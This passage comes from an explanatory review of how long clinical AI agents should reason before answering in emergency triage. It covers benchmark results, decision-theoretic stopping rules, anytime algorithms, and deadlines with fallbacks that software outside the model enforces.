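*Don't Wait to Reply* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the delay in seconds, which the Greek study did not. It uses AgentClinic, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient and then names a diagnosis. In a pilot, the researchers capped the number of reasoning tokens that two Qwen3 models could write before each reply and raised the cap in stages. Accuracy rose with more reasoning and peaked at an average of about 400 tokens, or four seconds, per reply. At the 60 tokens per second assumed in the example of the woman with the aching jaw, 400 tokens would take about seven seconds, compared with 58 seconds for the 3,500 tokens in that example.

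They then ran four other models on 214 simulated patients with and without thinking.

| Model | Accuracy, fast | Accuracy, thinking | Seconds per reply, fast | Seconds per reply, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.2% | 24.3% | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.5% | 46.7% | 0.22 | 2.56 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.3% | 48.1% | 0.22 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.8% | 37.4% | 0.17 | 2.23 |

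Each extra second per reply came with a gain of three to six points in accuracy, which is large for so short a wait. Even so, every model was wrong more often than right. The times are calculated at a fixed 100 tokens per second, so the waits would be longer on a slower server.

Thinking may even have shortened the consultation. Qwen3.6-27B needed 7.3 turns with thinking and 9.7 without, presumably because it asked better questions. Thinking added about 17 seconds of computing over the whole conversation, but a patient who types 30 to 60 words a minute needs 15 to 30 seconds for a fifteen-word answer, so 2.4 fewer exchanges would save 36 to 72 seconds. Llama-3.3-70B used ten turns either way, so thinking would have saved no typing time.

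Wang and colleagues also had the models reason about likely replies while the patient was still typing. Qwen3.6-27B then scored 47.4% with a wait of 1.43 seconds, making it slightly more accurate and 44% quicker than with ordinary thinking. This works best when replies are predictable, because much of the prepared reasoning becomes useless if the patient brings up something unexpected.

### Teams of agents and a running clock

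Some developers go further than a thinking mode and split the work among several agents that check one another. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Vivaldi, built for emergency patients. One agent plays the triage nurse, another the doctor, and a third the consultant who criticizes the doctor's view. A fourth writes and runs code to analyze the vital signs, and a fifth drafts the final assessment. The doctor agent can go through up to three rounds before concluding.

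For each of five models, Gabrielli and colleagues compared this system with a single pass by the same model. Six clinical experts reviewed the explanations. The two models classed as thinking models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, did worse with the extra structure. Their score for relevance to the patient fell from 95.5 to 81.0 out of 100, while the score for the other three models rose from 87.0 to 97.4. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the experts produced only 109 reviews. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that a model that already reasons well may lose focus when other agents add material.

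Both groups of models got better at assigning triage levels. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number out of 100, rose from 61.0 to 64.6 for the thinking models and from 40.7 to 65.4 for the others. In a single pass, the models missed all of the sickest patients (level 1), placing 80% of them in level 2 and 20% in level 3. The team of agents correctly identified 30% and placed the rest at least one level too low.

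The full process took from five to more than fourteen times as long as a single pass. GPT 5.2 averaged 478 seconds, about eight minutes, mostly because it kept writing "≤" where the programming language requires "<=", so its code crashed and it had to retry. The time spent on retries did not improve the answer. An eight-minute wait may be tolerable for a patient with a possible infection, but an answer that takes that long is useless for a level 1 patient who needs help breathing.

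The most reliable gains came from ordinary code, not a language model. Vivaldi's triage step calculates blood-pressure averages and a standard sepsis risk score directly from the readings. This raised the thinking models' results on the risk-score task from 63.6 to 100. A hospital could add these calculations to fast mode and get that improvement almost instantly.

In most tests, the patient's condition doesn't change while the model thinks. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) used a commercial training simulator in which the clock keeps running and the patient can get worse. The paper's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, treated a man with fever, cough and low oxygen 60 times. It completed the case in 88.3% of runs, compared with 77.8% for medical students, and took an average of 443 seconds, compared with 620 for the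 students. The students probably spent some of the extra time navigating the simulator's menus.

But the agent chose the correct diagnosis in only 55% of runs, compared with 94% for the students. It often answered sepsis when the simulator's correct answer was pneumonia, arguing that the pneumonia had caused sepsis. As evidence came in, the average probability it gave to pneumonia fell from 63.9% to 47.0%. In the run that Meincke and colleagues describe in detail, the agent gave oxygen, fluids and antibiotics, which a patient with either diagnosis would need. An error that leaves treatment unchanged does far less harm than one that delays it, but both lower a score based only on diagnosis by the same amount.

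Across the study's four cases, the probability the agent assigned to the true diagnosis changed more in early steps than in later ones. In runs that reached the seventh step, it moved by an average of 14.9 points over the first two steps and 6.2 points over the sixth and seventh. Each step added new facts as well as more computation, so the decline does not measure the benefit of thinking alone.

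Meincke and colleagues also conclude that the agent was well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often it was right. Their main evidence is that it was correct in every step where it gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 60%. This would be true of any agent, because a diagnosis with more than half the probability must be the top choice. A test of calibration would group the steps by the agent's confidence in its top choice and check how often that choice was correct. Without that test, these figures don't justify letting an agent stop early whenever it reports high confidence.

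### A stronger model and a longer pause

The best-known result in this field comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026). They took 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department and asked OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians for up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each visit. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table gives the share of cases in which the list included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

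| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients, and the two physicians were right for 42 and 38. This is good evidence that a reasoning model can suggest useful diagnoses from an untidy real record, and o1 is now an old model. But it is weak evidence for the value of a pause, because the study's other AI, GPT-4o, differs from o1 in training as well as in how long it reasons, and nobody tested o1 with less time. *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* has the same limitation. In its test on medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than OpenAI's o3-mini-high and took much longer, but they are different models.

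Diagnosis is also a different task from triage. A nurse can correctly send a patient straight to a doctor without knowing what is wrong, and a doctor can make the correct diagnosis but misjudge how urgent it is. On a set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appeared in the model's list at triage. For an emergency department, that measure may matter more than overall accuracy. An early version of o1 included a median of 92%, not significantly more than the older GPT-4 or the physicians.

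In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, described the model as a second set of eyes. He thinks its most obvious use is detecting when a doctor may be going in the wrong direction. In that role, it could reason while the doctor works, without delaying care.

### Triage support already in use

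Some hospitals already use AI at triage, though the best-documented tool doesn't pause to reason. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, describes a risk model trained on each hospital's own records. The model estimates a patient's chances of needing intensive care, emergency surgery or admission, and converts them into a suggested triage level. The nurse sees the suggestion within seconds, with a short explanation, and makes the decision.

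Levin and colleagues compared 170,723 visits to three emergency departments in the 180 days before and after each adopted the tool. The share of patients rated at the less urgent levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes. Several of the researchers work for the tool's maker, and a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude every other cause. The shift towards less urgent ratings is good only if those patients were in fact less urgent, and neither length of stay nor hospital revenue can establish that.

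Ashour (2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 studies of AI and other digital triage tools. Four of the studies tested how well AI predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults. Their pooled score was 0.874, meaning that the AI would assign a higher risk to a patient who deteriorated than to one who did not about 87% of the time. This score measures how well the AI ranks patients by risk, not how many a hospital would miss at the threshold it chose for acting.

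To fill that gap, Ashour modeled 10,000 emergency visits. Under the model's assumptions, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and cause 45 to 120 more false escalations. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there would be between three and four extra false escalations for each additional critical illness caught. Most clinicians would probably accept that ratio on a quiet day, but in a full department each false escalation may delay care for a patient who is truly ill. These projections compare AI-assisted triage with conventional triage, so they don't measure what longer thinking would add.

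### What the gain depends on

On some tasks, thinking makes a model less accurate. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* tested whether models sent patients to the right specialist. The largest Qwen3 model was right in 69.6% of cases in its ordinary version and 66.7% in its thinking version, which took 162 seconds per case. For a smaller Qwen3 model, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 43.8%, with thinking taking 29 seconds per case. Cut-off or malformed answers, rather than the reasoning itself, may explain some of a drop that large. Whatever the cause, a hospital would have waited longer for a less accurate answer. In the Greek study, thinking improved GPT-5's performance on a similar task, raising its kappa for choosing a clinic from 0.229 to 0.416, so results from one model family are a poor guide to another.

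Triage also depends on local rules that a model can't work out by reasoning. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* found that asking models to reason step by step brought little or no benefit in emergency triage. Small models fine-tuned on past triage decisions did well where there were enough examples, ranking second or third on several measures. Better instructions can help in the same way. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, which tested 23 models, a detailed prompt cut the variation between models more than fivefold, and more expensive models no longer did better. A hospital should therefore improve its prompt before giving the model more time to think, since a better prompt adds little delay.

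The gain from longer thinking also depends on how much information is missing. In the Boston cases, o1's accuracy rose by 14.5 points between triage and admission as the record filled up. That rise was larger than its lead over the first physician at triage, but smaller than its 17.1-point lead over the second. The first physician improved by 23.6 points and nearly caught up with o1. Reasoning may help most when there are few facts but they already suggest a diagnosis.

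Finally, extra reasoning can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* tested prompts that had models imitate how people reason in practice. In each case, someone asked whether to seek care. With the default prompt, the models recognized 13.4% of the cases that people could safely manage at home, compared with 29.8% with the best new prompt. But the share of emergencies they caught fell from 100% to 98%.

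Suppose 10,000 people ask for advice, of whom 100 have an emergency and 3,000 could look after themselves. The new prompt would spare 492 people an unnecessary visit but miss two emergencies, so it helps on balance only if one missed emergency is less harmful than 246 unnecessary visits. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had an emergency, it would miss 20, and the threshold would fall to about 25 visits. The 98% detection rate for emergencies comes from repeated runs of just two cases, so a hospital would need to test many more emergency cases before relying on either threshold.

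## Deciding when to stop thinking

Choosing how long to pause requires measuring the gain from thinking and the harm from delay in the same units. Rational metareasoning does this by treating each further stretch of thinking as an action with its own expected benefit and harm. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the approach in the late 1980s for programs that play games. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, reduced it to two steps. The program keeps doing whichever computation has the highest net expected benefit until none has a positive one, then makes the move that looks best. Under this rule, a clinical AI agent keeps thinking only while the expected gain exceeds the harm from delay. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applied the rule to language models, and *Late but Valuable* (2026) restates it for models working under deadlines.

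### A threshold that moves

Researchers at Stanford applied the same idea to emergency medicine. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989), a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing and nobody treats her, her heart may stop. If they aren't failing and she is put on the ventilator, she may catch pneumonia and need a long time to come off it.

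The right choice depends on whether the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{K}{K+B}$$

*K* is the harm of ventilating a patient who doesn't need it, and *B* is the benefit to one who does. If *K* is a quarter of *B*, the threshold for recommending ventilation is a 0.2 probability that the patient needs it. More computing is useful only if it might move the estimate across that threshold. Once a program has narrowed the probability to between 0.6 and 0.8, it should stop, because no value in that range would change the recommendation.

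Delay also changes the threshold. If waiting halves the benefit of the ventilator, *p*\* rises from 0.2 to 0.33, so a patient with a 25% chance of respiratory failure should have gone on the ventilator at the start but should not go on it after the delay.

In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) measured the harm of delay by asking a decision maker to imagine a treatment that either cures the emergency instantly or kills the patient painlessly. They looked for the risk of death that would make this gamble exactly as attractive as ordinary treatment at a given time. The later the ordinary treatment, the larger the risk a person would accept. They expressed the harm of waiting as the increase in that risk per second of delay, in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death).

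Horvitz and Rutledge's program, Protos, alternated between working on the medical problem and estimating whether more work would be worth the delay. In one breathing problem it stopped after 20 seconds. When they made the same problem less urgent, it worked for 40 seconds and gave the same advice. In another case, a patient with very low blood pressure had either a failing heart, which calls for removing fluid, or too little blood volume, which calls for adding it. Protos took 115 seconds to recommend treating the heart. With lower blood pressure it took 30 seconds, because they had made the value of that treatment decay eight times as fast, as *e*^(−0.008*t*) instead of *e*^(−0.001*t*).

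With *t* in seconds, the treatment lost 11% of its value during the 115-second pause and 21% during the 30-second pause for the sicker patient. If Protos had taken 115 seconds for the sicker patient too, the treatment would have lost 60% of its value. These were simplified examples, not trials on patients, but they show why one pause length cannot suit every patient.

### The longest pause worth taking

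An agent's thinking mode usually gives no answer until it has finished, so a hospital has to accept or reject the whole pause. Let Δ*p* be the gain in the chance of a correct decision, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, and *c* the loss per minute of delay. A pause of *t* minutes gains Δ*p* × *L* on average and costs *c* × *t*. The two are equal at

$$t^* = \frac{\Delta p \times L}{c}$$

and any longer pause does more harm than good. *L* and *c* must use the same unit, which here is the added probability of a bad outcome such as death. All the inputs below are assumptions.

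| | Cardiac arrest | Septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the chance of a correct decision, Δ*p* | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Loss from a wrong decision, *L* | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Loss per minute, *c* | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| Longest worthwhile pause, *t*\* | 13 seconds | 12 minutes |

The arrest column uses the steeper reading of the survival figures for ventricular fibrillation without chest compressions, which is a loss of 10 percentage points a minute. The septic shock column uses three extra deaths per 10,000 patients for each minute. In Protos's units, these rates are about 1,700 and 5 micromorts a second.

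With the arrest inputs, the harm from spending an extra 58 seconds thinking about the woman with the aching jaw would be nearly five times the benefit, compared with about a twelfth of the benefit with the septic shock inputs.

A hospital that doesn't know Δ*p* can still calculate an upper limit on average thinking time. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that the best possible policy never performs more computations, on average, than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If fast mode is right 85% of the time, perfect thinking could raise the probability of being right by at most 0.15, which limits average thinking time to 27 seconds for the arrest and 25 minutes for septic shock. Thinking can rightly run longer in a single case. The paper gives an example in which the best policy has a small chance of continuing past any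 given time limit, because the evidence keeps returning to an even balance.

### When each second adds less

If the agent can stop at any moment, the comparison changes. Suppose its accuracy after *t* seconds of thinking is

$$p(t) = 0.85 + 0.10\,(1 - e^{-t/20})$$

Accuracy starts at 85% and approaches 95%, with each second of thinking adding less than the one before. The agent should stop when the gain from another second, *L* × *p*′(*t*), falls to the cost of that second, where the slope *p*′(*t*) is 0.005*e*^(−*t*/20).

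In the arrest, the benefit of the first second of thinking is 0.005 × 0.30 = 0.0015, and the harm from the delay is 0.10/60 = 0.0017. The benefit shrinks with each later second, so the agent should act at once. In septic shock, the first second's benefit is 0.00025 and its harm is 0.000005, a ratio of 50 to 1. The benefit falls to the level of the harm after 20 × ln 50, or about 78 seconds.

These answers differ from 13 seconds and 12 minutes because *t*\* is a break-even point, where harm from the delay cancels the gain. The marginal rule gives the point where the gain exceeds the harm by the most. The next table applies the accuracy curve to 10,000 patients with septic shock.

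| Time spent thinking | Bad outcomes avoided by better decisions | Bad outcomes caused by delay | Net avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | 35 | 1 | 34 |
| 60 seconds | 48 | 3 | 45 |
| 78 seconds | 49 | 4 | 45 |
| 2 minutes | 50 | 6 | 44 |
| 12 minutes | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| 16 minutes 40 seconds | 50 | 50 | 0 |

An agent that thought for 12 minutes would still do more good than harm, but it would lose about two-thirds of the benefit available at 78 seconds. The benefit barely changes between one and two minutes, so a hospital doesn't need a precise estimate to get most of it.

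The arrest result needs a different explanation. On this curve, the agent takes 24 seconds to gain seven points, which exceeds the 13-second limit. Stopping at 13 seconds doesn't help either, because the agent would have gained only 4.7 points, worth 0.014, which is less than the 0.021 lost to the delay.

The marginal rule can fail when progress comes in jumps. If an agent gains nothing for ten seconds and then gains all seven points, it will stop immediately if it looks only one second ahead, although a ten-second pause is worth taking even in the arrest. Hay and colleagues found that looking only one step ahead tends to stop deliberation too early, since changing a decision often takes several steps. They also proved that the best policy continues whenever one more step looks worthwhile by itself. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989)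 had conceded that the one-step assumption is untenable in general, though their program still beat a standard one at Othello. In Protos, the estimated value of continuing sometimes became positive again after falling to zero, so Horvitz and Rutledge added versions that looked two or more steps ahead.

### Answers that are ready at any time

The marginal rule is useful in practice only if the agent has an answer to give when it stops. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a method that can stop at any point and return some answer, and whose answers improve predictably with more time. Its example was a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt and sometimes has very little time to classify the next one. With a conventional method, which returns nothing until it finishes, the robot has to fall back on a default whenever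 time runs short.

They also worked out that, among several problems with diminishing returns, each slice of computing time should go to the problem where it adds the most. In an emergency department with one busy server, the agent would think next about the patient whose care would gain most from it, regardless of who arrived first. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveyed the harder problem of controlling a system made up of several such algorithms. A clinical agent that summarizes a record, searches for evidence and then reasons has this problem, because time spent on one step leaves less for the next.

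A language model in thinking mode isn't an anytime algorithm by default, but an operator can make it behave somewhat like one by interrupting its reasoning and asking for a provisional answer. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) did this at intervals while a model worked out someone's future age. The correct answer was 109, and the provisional answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The model had the answer after 512 tokens and used about as many again confirming it. But 119 is further from 109 than the 112 before it, so this model's answers don't have the steady improvement that Dean and Boddy required.

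### How current models adjust their thinking

The simplest control is the effort setting, which the operator chooses before the model starts. It doesn't fix how much the model reasons about any one patient.

A router sends easy cases to a fast model and the rest to a slower one. If 80% of patients get an answer in 2 seconds and 20% in 60 seconds, the average wait is 13.6 seconds, but the difficult cases, some of which are also the most urgent, still wait a minute. The router can also mistake a hard case for an easy one. If it sends a patient with an aching jaw to the fast model because the pain looks like a dental problem, it skips the thinking that might have found a heart attack. Some developers build the choice into the model. Dong and colleagues describe MARM, a medical model trained to answer directly or after a short or long chain of reasoning, depending on the question.

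Early stopping cuts reasoning off after it has started. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with seven reasoning models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, two of them medical. The researchers recorded each model's full reasoning, then calculated what would have happened with a cutoff. In one version, the model had to answer from its unfinished reasoning. In the other, a separate model called Jev read roughly the last 1,000 tokens and chose an option. Jev scores the options directly without writing text, so it answers quickly and cheaply. The longest waits below assume 60 tokens a second and exclude the time for the final answer.

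| Reasoning limit | Longest wait | Accuracy, same model answers | Accuracy, Jev answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 8 s | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| 1,500 tokens | 25 s | 71.7% | 75.8% |
| 4,000 tokens | 67 s | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 133 s | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| 16,000 tokens | 267 s | 76.8% | 77.0% |

Without a cutoff, the models averaged 76.9%. The gains diminish much as in the invented curve. When a model answers for itself, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 tokens adds 6.2 points, but raising it from 8,000 to 16,000 adds 0.6. With a limit of 1,500 tokens and Jev answering, the estimated response time was less than a third of the full run's.

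Stopping at that limit barely changed Jev's scores on medical questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 95.0% with truncated reasoning and 95.1% with the full run. On the harder MedXpertQA, it scored 49.9% with truncated reasoning and 48.9% with the full run. Some reasoning was still necessary, since Jev scored only 32.2% on MedXpertQA without any. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same cutoff lowered its score by 6.3 points, so a limit that suits one kind of question may be too short for another.

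Wang, Xue and colleagues also tested adaptive rules that checked the reasoning every 500 tokens and stopped when the answer looked settled. A fixed limit tuned to each model and question set reduced computation by 63.3% and accuracy by 0.13 points. The best adaptive rule reduced computation by 71.3% and accuracy by 0.58 points. On the medical questions, it saved only about three percentage points more computation than the fixed limit. A well-chosen fixed limit therefore provided most of the savings.

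A hospital should also try a lower effort setting before building anything more elaborate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna alone at low effort cost less than every combination of a reasoning model and Jev at 1,500 tokens, and was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons. The study's savings come from replaying saved reasoning rather than interrupting live runs, and its accuracy scores count a missed emergency the same as any other mistake. But its multiple-choice format resembles triage, where the agent picks one of five levels.

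### What the rule needs to know

Protos could predict how quickly its estimates would converge, but language models come with no such guarantee, so the agent must estimate how much thinking will help before doing it. Past cases can provide an average, but comparing long runs with short ones is misleading. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so longer runs could look less accurate even if the extra reasoning helped. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) instead proposes running the same model on the same question with randomly assigned token limits. A hospital could do this with old records and plot its own curve of accuracy against token limit, without making a patient wait.

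The agent still can't tell from an average curve whether a particular patient needs more thought. It could rely on its own confidence, but if that is poorly calibrated, it will stop at the wrong time. Overconfidence does the most damage in hard cases that look easy. Suppose an agent in the septic shock example reports 99% confidence when it is right 85% of the time. It would calculate that even perfect thinking justifies a delay of at most 100 seconds, when the true limit is 25 minutes.

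Some evidence suggests that models contain a better signal than the one they report. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) found that models working on mathematics problems contain implicit information about a suitable stopping point, but that the usual way of generating text obscures it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) used a separate reasoning process to direct the work, and its judgments of the results were more reliable than the confidence of the components that produced them. Neither result shows that such signals work for triage.

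Estimating the gain also takes time. Horvitz and colleagues warned that this overhead could be significant and suggested doing some of the analysis in advance. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) studied how to divide time between solving a problem and planning how to solve it. If an agent reasons for eight seconds and then spends two checking whether to continue, a fifth of the patient's wait is spent checking. Protos kept its estimates simple and counted the time they took.

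Treating *c* as constant is also a simplification. Just before a treatment window closes, the agent should compare the length of its pause with the minutes remaining instead of using an average rate.

Staff can sometimes lower *c* by taking a reversible first step. In the arrest example, when chest compressions cut *c* to about a third, *t*\* rises from 13 to 38 seconds, and the marginal rule changes from acting at once to thinking for 20 seconds. Giving oxygen to a breathless patient may also allow more time to think. The step has to be safe under every diagnosis still being considered, and it may make the thinking harder, as compressions do when they disturb the signal that a defibrillator reads. A hospital should find out what a nurse could safely do during the pause before asking for a faster model.

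### Fixed limits or the agent's own choice

The argument for letting the agent choose how long to think is that patients differ in ways no table of limits can cover. Protos needed 115 seconds for one patient and 30 for a sicker one with the same possible diagnoses. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) trains agents to choose how long to plan while their surroundings keep changing. These agents learn from the results of their delays, with no artificial penalty for time. A hospital can't let an agent learn this way on real patients, so the agent would have to train in a simulator. Its timing could be only as good as the simulator's model of how patients get worse.

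The evidence that today's models can ration their own thinking is weak. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a single token budget for the whole exam. Each question showed its point value, and the models could skip questions or work in any order. They mostly worked in the order given (a correlation of 0.68 between a question's position and when the model worked on it), and the effort they spent on a question had little relation to its points (correlations between 0 and 0.11). On the 20-question exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than five questions and gave 69% of the questions no reasoning. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it towards the questions worth more points.

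These were mathematics and code problems, but the same behavior would be dangerous in a waiting room. An agent that received 20 patients in one request might think hard about the first few and ignore someone having a heart attack further down the list. Giving each patient a separate run with its own limit avoids this, and ordinary software can decide which case to run first.

Clinicians can also inspect fixed limits and know how long they will wait, and these limits need not sacrifice much accuracy. Dong and colleagues compared fixed limits with learned stopping rules on 15 combinations of model and task, allowing at most 5% of questions to go wrong because of an early stop. Fixed limits saved 20.5% of tokens on average and learned rules saved 22.7%, but neither was better in every combination. However, a limit tuned on one task doesn't carry over safely to another. When they moved policies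 between tasks, losses exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 pairs, and retuning on the new task brought losses back under the target every time. A limit chosen for chest pain therefore needs a new test before a hospital uses it for children with fever.

It is safer for people to set the maximum pause and let the agent stop sooner only where tests show that its early stops don't miss emergencies. The maximum has to allow for what the patient might have, because the agent often starts thinking before anyone knows the diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a 98% chance of a condition that worsens at the septic shock rate and a 2% chance of one that worsens at the arrest rate. The average harm from delay is then 0.0023 a minute, almost eight times the septic shock rate. With the other septic shock inputs unchanged, the longest worthwhile pause falls from 12 minutes to about 90 seconds.

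## Setting a deadline and an action for when time runs out

A maximum pause protects a patient only if something happens when it runs out. Suppose a hospital sets a limit of 90 seconds and the agent is still writing when time runs out. Someone must already have decided what happens next, and something other than the agent must make it happen. The procedure has five steps.

1. Start the clock when the evidence becomes available, not when the software sends it to the model.
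2. Work back from the moment when someone has to act. If the longest acceptable pause is 90 seconds and a nurse needs 30 to notice and read the message, the agent has 60.
3. Choose a fallback action that suits the patients whose answers are likely to be late.
4. Give the timer and the fallback to ordinary software outside the model.
5. Judge the system by the actions it carried out, including every fallback.

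Most of the evidence for these steps comes from outside medicine. The fullest test is *Late but Valuable*, a November 2026 paper on automated laboratories. In it, a language model reads simulated measurements of an optical fiber or a batch of quantum dots (semiconductor nanoparticles) and accepts or rejects the sample. If the model answers late, the system rejects the sample. The study involved no patients and no real laboratory, but because it was simulated, the researchers could calculate exactly what each answer was worth, which nobody can do in an emergency department.

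### When the clock starts

Vendors usually measure latency from when the request is sent, but the patient has been waiting since the evidence appeared. *Late but Valuable* timed Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, both ways. On 600 decisions timed from the request, 98.8% of fast answers and 54.5% of thinking answers met a deadline of 2.1 seconds. On another 600 timed from the measurement, at least 96.5% of answers in each mode were late. The model was about as quick as before, but the software around it spaced out the requests, which added a median of 4.6 seconds.

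Hospitals have delays like this too. A blood result may sit in the laboratory's system until the record system next checks for new results. If it checks every five minutes, the average wait is two and a half minutes.

### Why the limit belongs outside the model

It would be simpler to tell the agent how long it has. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, where they interrupted models partway through mathematics and programming problems. When asked to answer faster, some models stopped reasoning at once and answered wrongly. The researchers call this panic, and it caused over 90% of the new errors when the request came 30% of the way through.

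They also tried closing the reasoning section and demanding an answer. Accuracy then mostly rose with the amount of reasoning already done, as a deadline requires. But models interrupted early often kept reasoning inside the answer, which made it up to ten times as long. A forced stop therefore doesn't guarantee a prompt answer, so the software must also be able to stop waiting for one. Its timer should run on a different machine from the model so that it keeps running if the model's server freezes.

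New evidence, such as a second blood pressure reading, can arrive while the agent is thinking. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by up to 60% when they added an update late in the reasoning, often because the model failed to check and use the new information. Adding a short instruction fixed this on easier problems but not harder ones. A hospital could restart the agent with the new reading, as long as it keeps the original deadline. Otherwise, a patient whose readings keep changing, who may well be the sickest, could wait indefinitely.

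### Late answers can be the valuable ones

A hospital can estimate what an agent delivers by multiplying how often it is on time by the average quality of its answers, but only if its late answers are as good on average as its punctual ones.

An answer's value here is its gain over the fallback. An answer that agrees with the fallback gains nothing, because the same thing would have happened without it. Suppose an agent's answers gain 0.2 on average and half arrive on time. Multiplying the two gives an estimated gain of 0.1 per case. That estimate is too high if the agent is slowest on the cases where it helps most. If on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones would have gained 0.35, the average is still 0.2, but the agent delivers only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per case, a quarter of the estimate.

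The size of the error follows from a little algebra. Let *t* be the share of answers that arrive on time, and let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the average gains of on-time and late answers. The average over all answers is *t v*₁ + (1 − *t*)*v*₂. Multiplying it by *t* and subtracting what the agent really delivers, *t v*₁, leaves

$$\text{error} = t\,(1-t)\,(v_2 - v_1)$$

With the numbers above, this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is how far the estimate of 0.1 exceeds the 0.025 that the agent delivers. Multiplying gives the right result if every answer is punctual or every answer is late. For a given difference in value, the error is largest when half are late. If some answers are unusable, the formula applies to the usable ones, and the error is the result multiplied by their share of all answers.

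### What the laboratory simulation found

*Late but Valuable* first checked that thinking improved Haiku's decisions when time didn't matter. A correct acceptance scored 1, a wrong one scored -1, and a rejection scored 0, minus a tiny penalty for handling the sample. On 1,200 decisions, thinking at low effort cut the average shortfall from the best possible choice from 0.268 to 0.057. In fast mode, Haiku often missed that no time remained for another measurement, and avoiding this mistake accounted for much of the gain.

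The researchers detected no further gain from medium or high effort. The shortfall changed by less than 0.01 at each step, with margins of error of about 0.02. However, the share of answers arriving within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort.

The model was then given deadlines and only two choices, accept or reject. With a 60-second deadline, thinking delivered 0.123 more per decision than fast mode, but with a 2.1-second deadline it delivered only 0.005 more.

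That comparison used new answers at each deadline, so it couldn't distinguish the effect of losing answers from the effect of answers changing. The researchers therefore collected one answer per mode on 1,200 new decisions, then worked out which would have met a 2.1-second deadline.

| | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96.3% | 45.3% |
| Average gain, on-time answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
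| Average gain, late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Estimate from multiplying | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| Gain delivered | 0.049 | 0.023 |

Multiplying gives an estimate for thinking that is 50% higher than for fast mode, but thinking actually achieved less than half as much as fast mode. Some of the error comes from mixing different kinds of decision. When the researchers compared decisions of the same kind, the estimate for thinking fell to 0.047, still twice the actual result.

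Haiku sets its own amount of reasoning in thinking mode, and 96.1% of the thinking-mode answers that met the 2.1-second deadline used no reasoning tokens. Harder decisions may both take longer and offer more to gain, so the study can't show how much of the extra value came from the thinking itself.

In a repeat on 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more than on-time ones, 0.206 against 0.066, and multiplying again overstated thinking's advantage. But the ranking of the two modes did not replicate, because this time thinking delivered 0.025 more than fast mode, with a margin of error that includes zero. The evidence that multiplying misleads is much stronger than the evidence that fast mode is better at 2.1 seconds.

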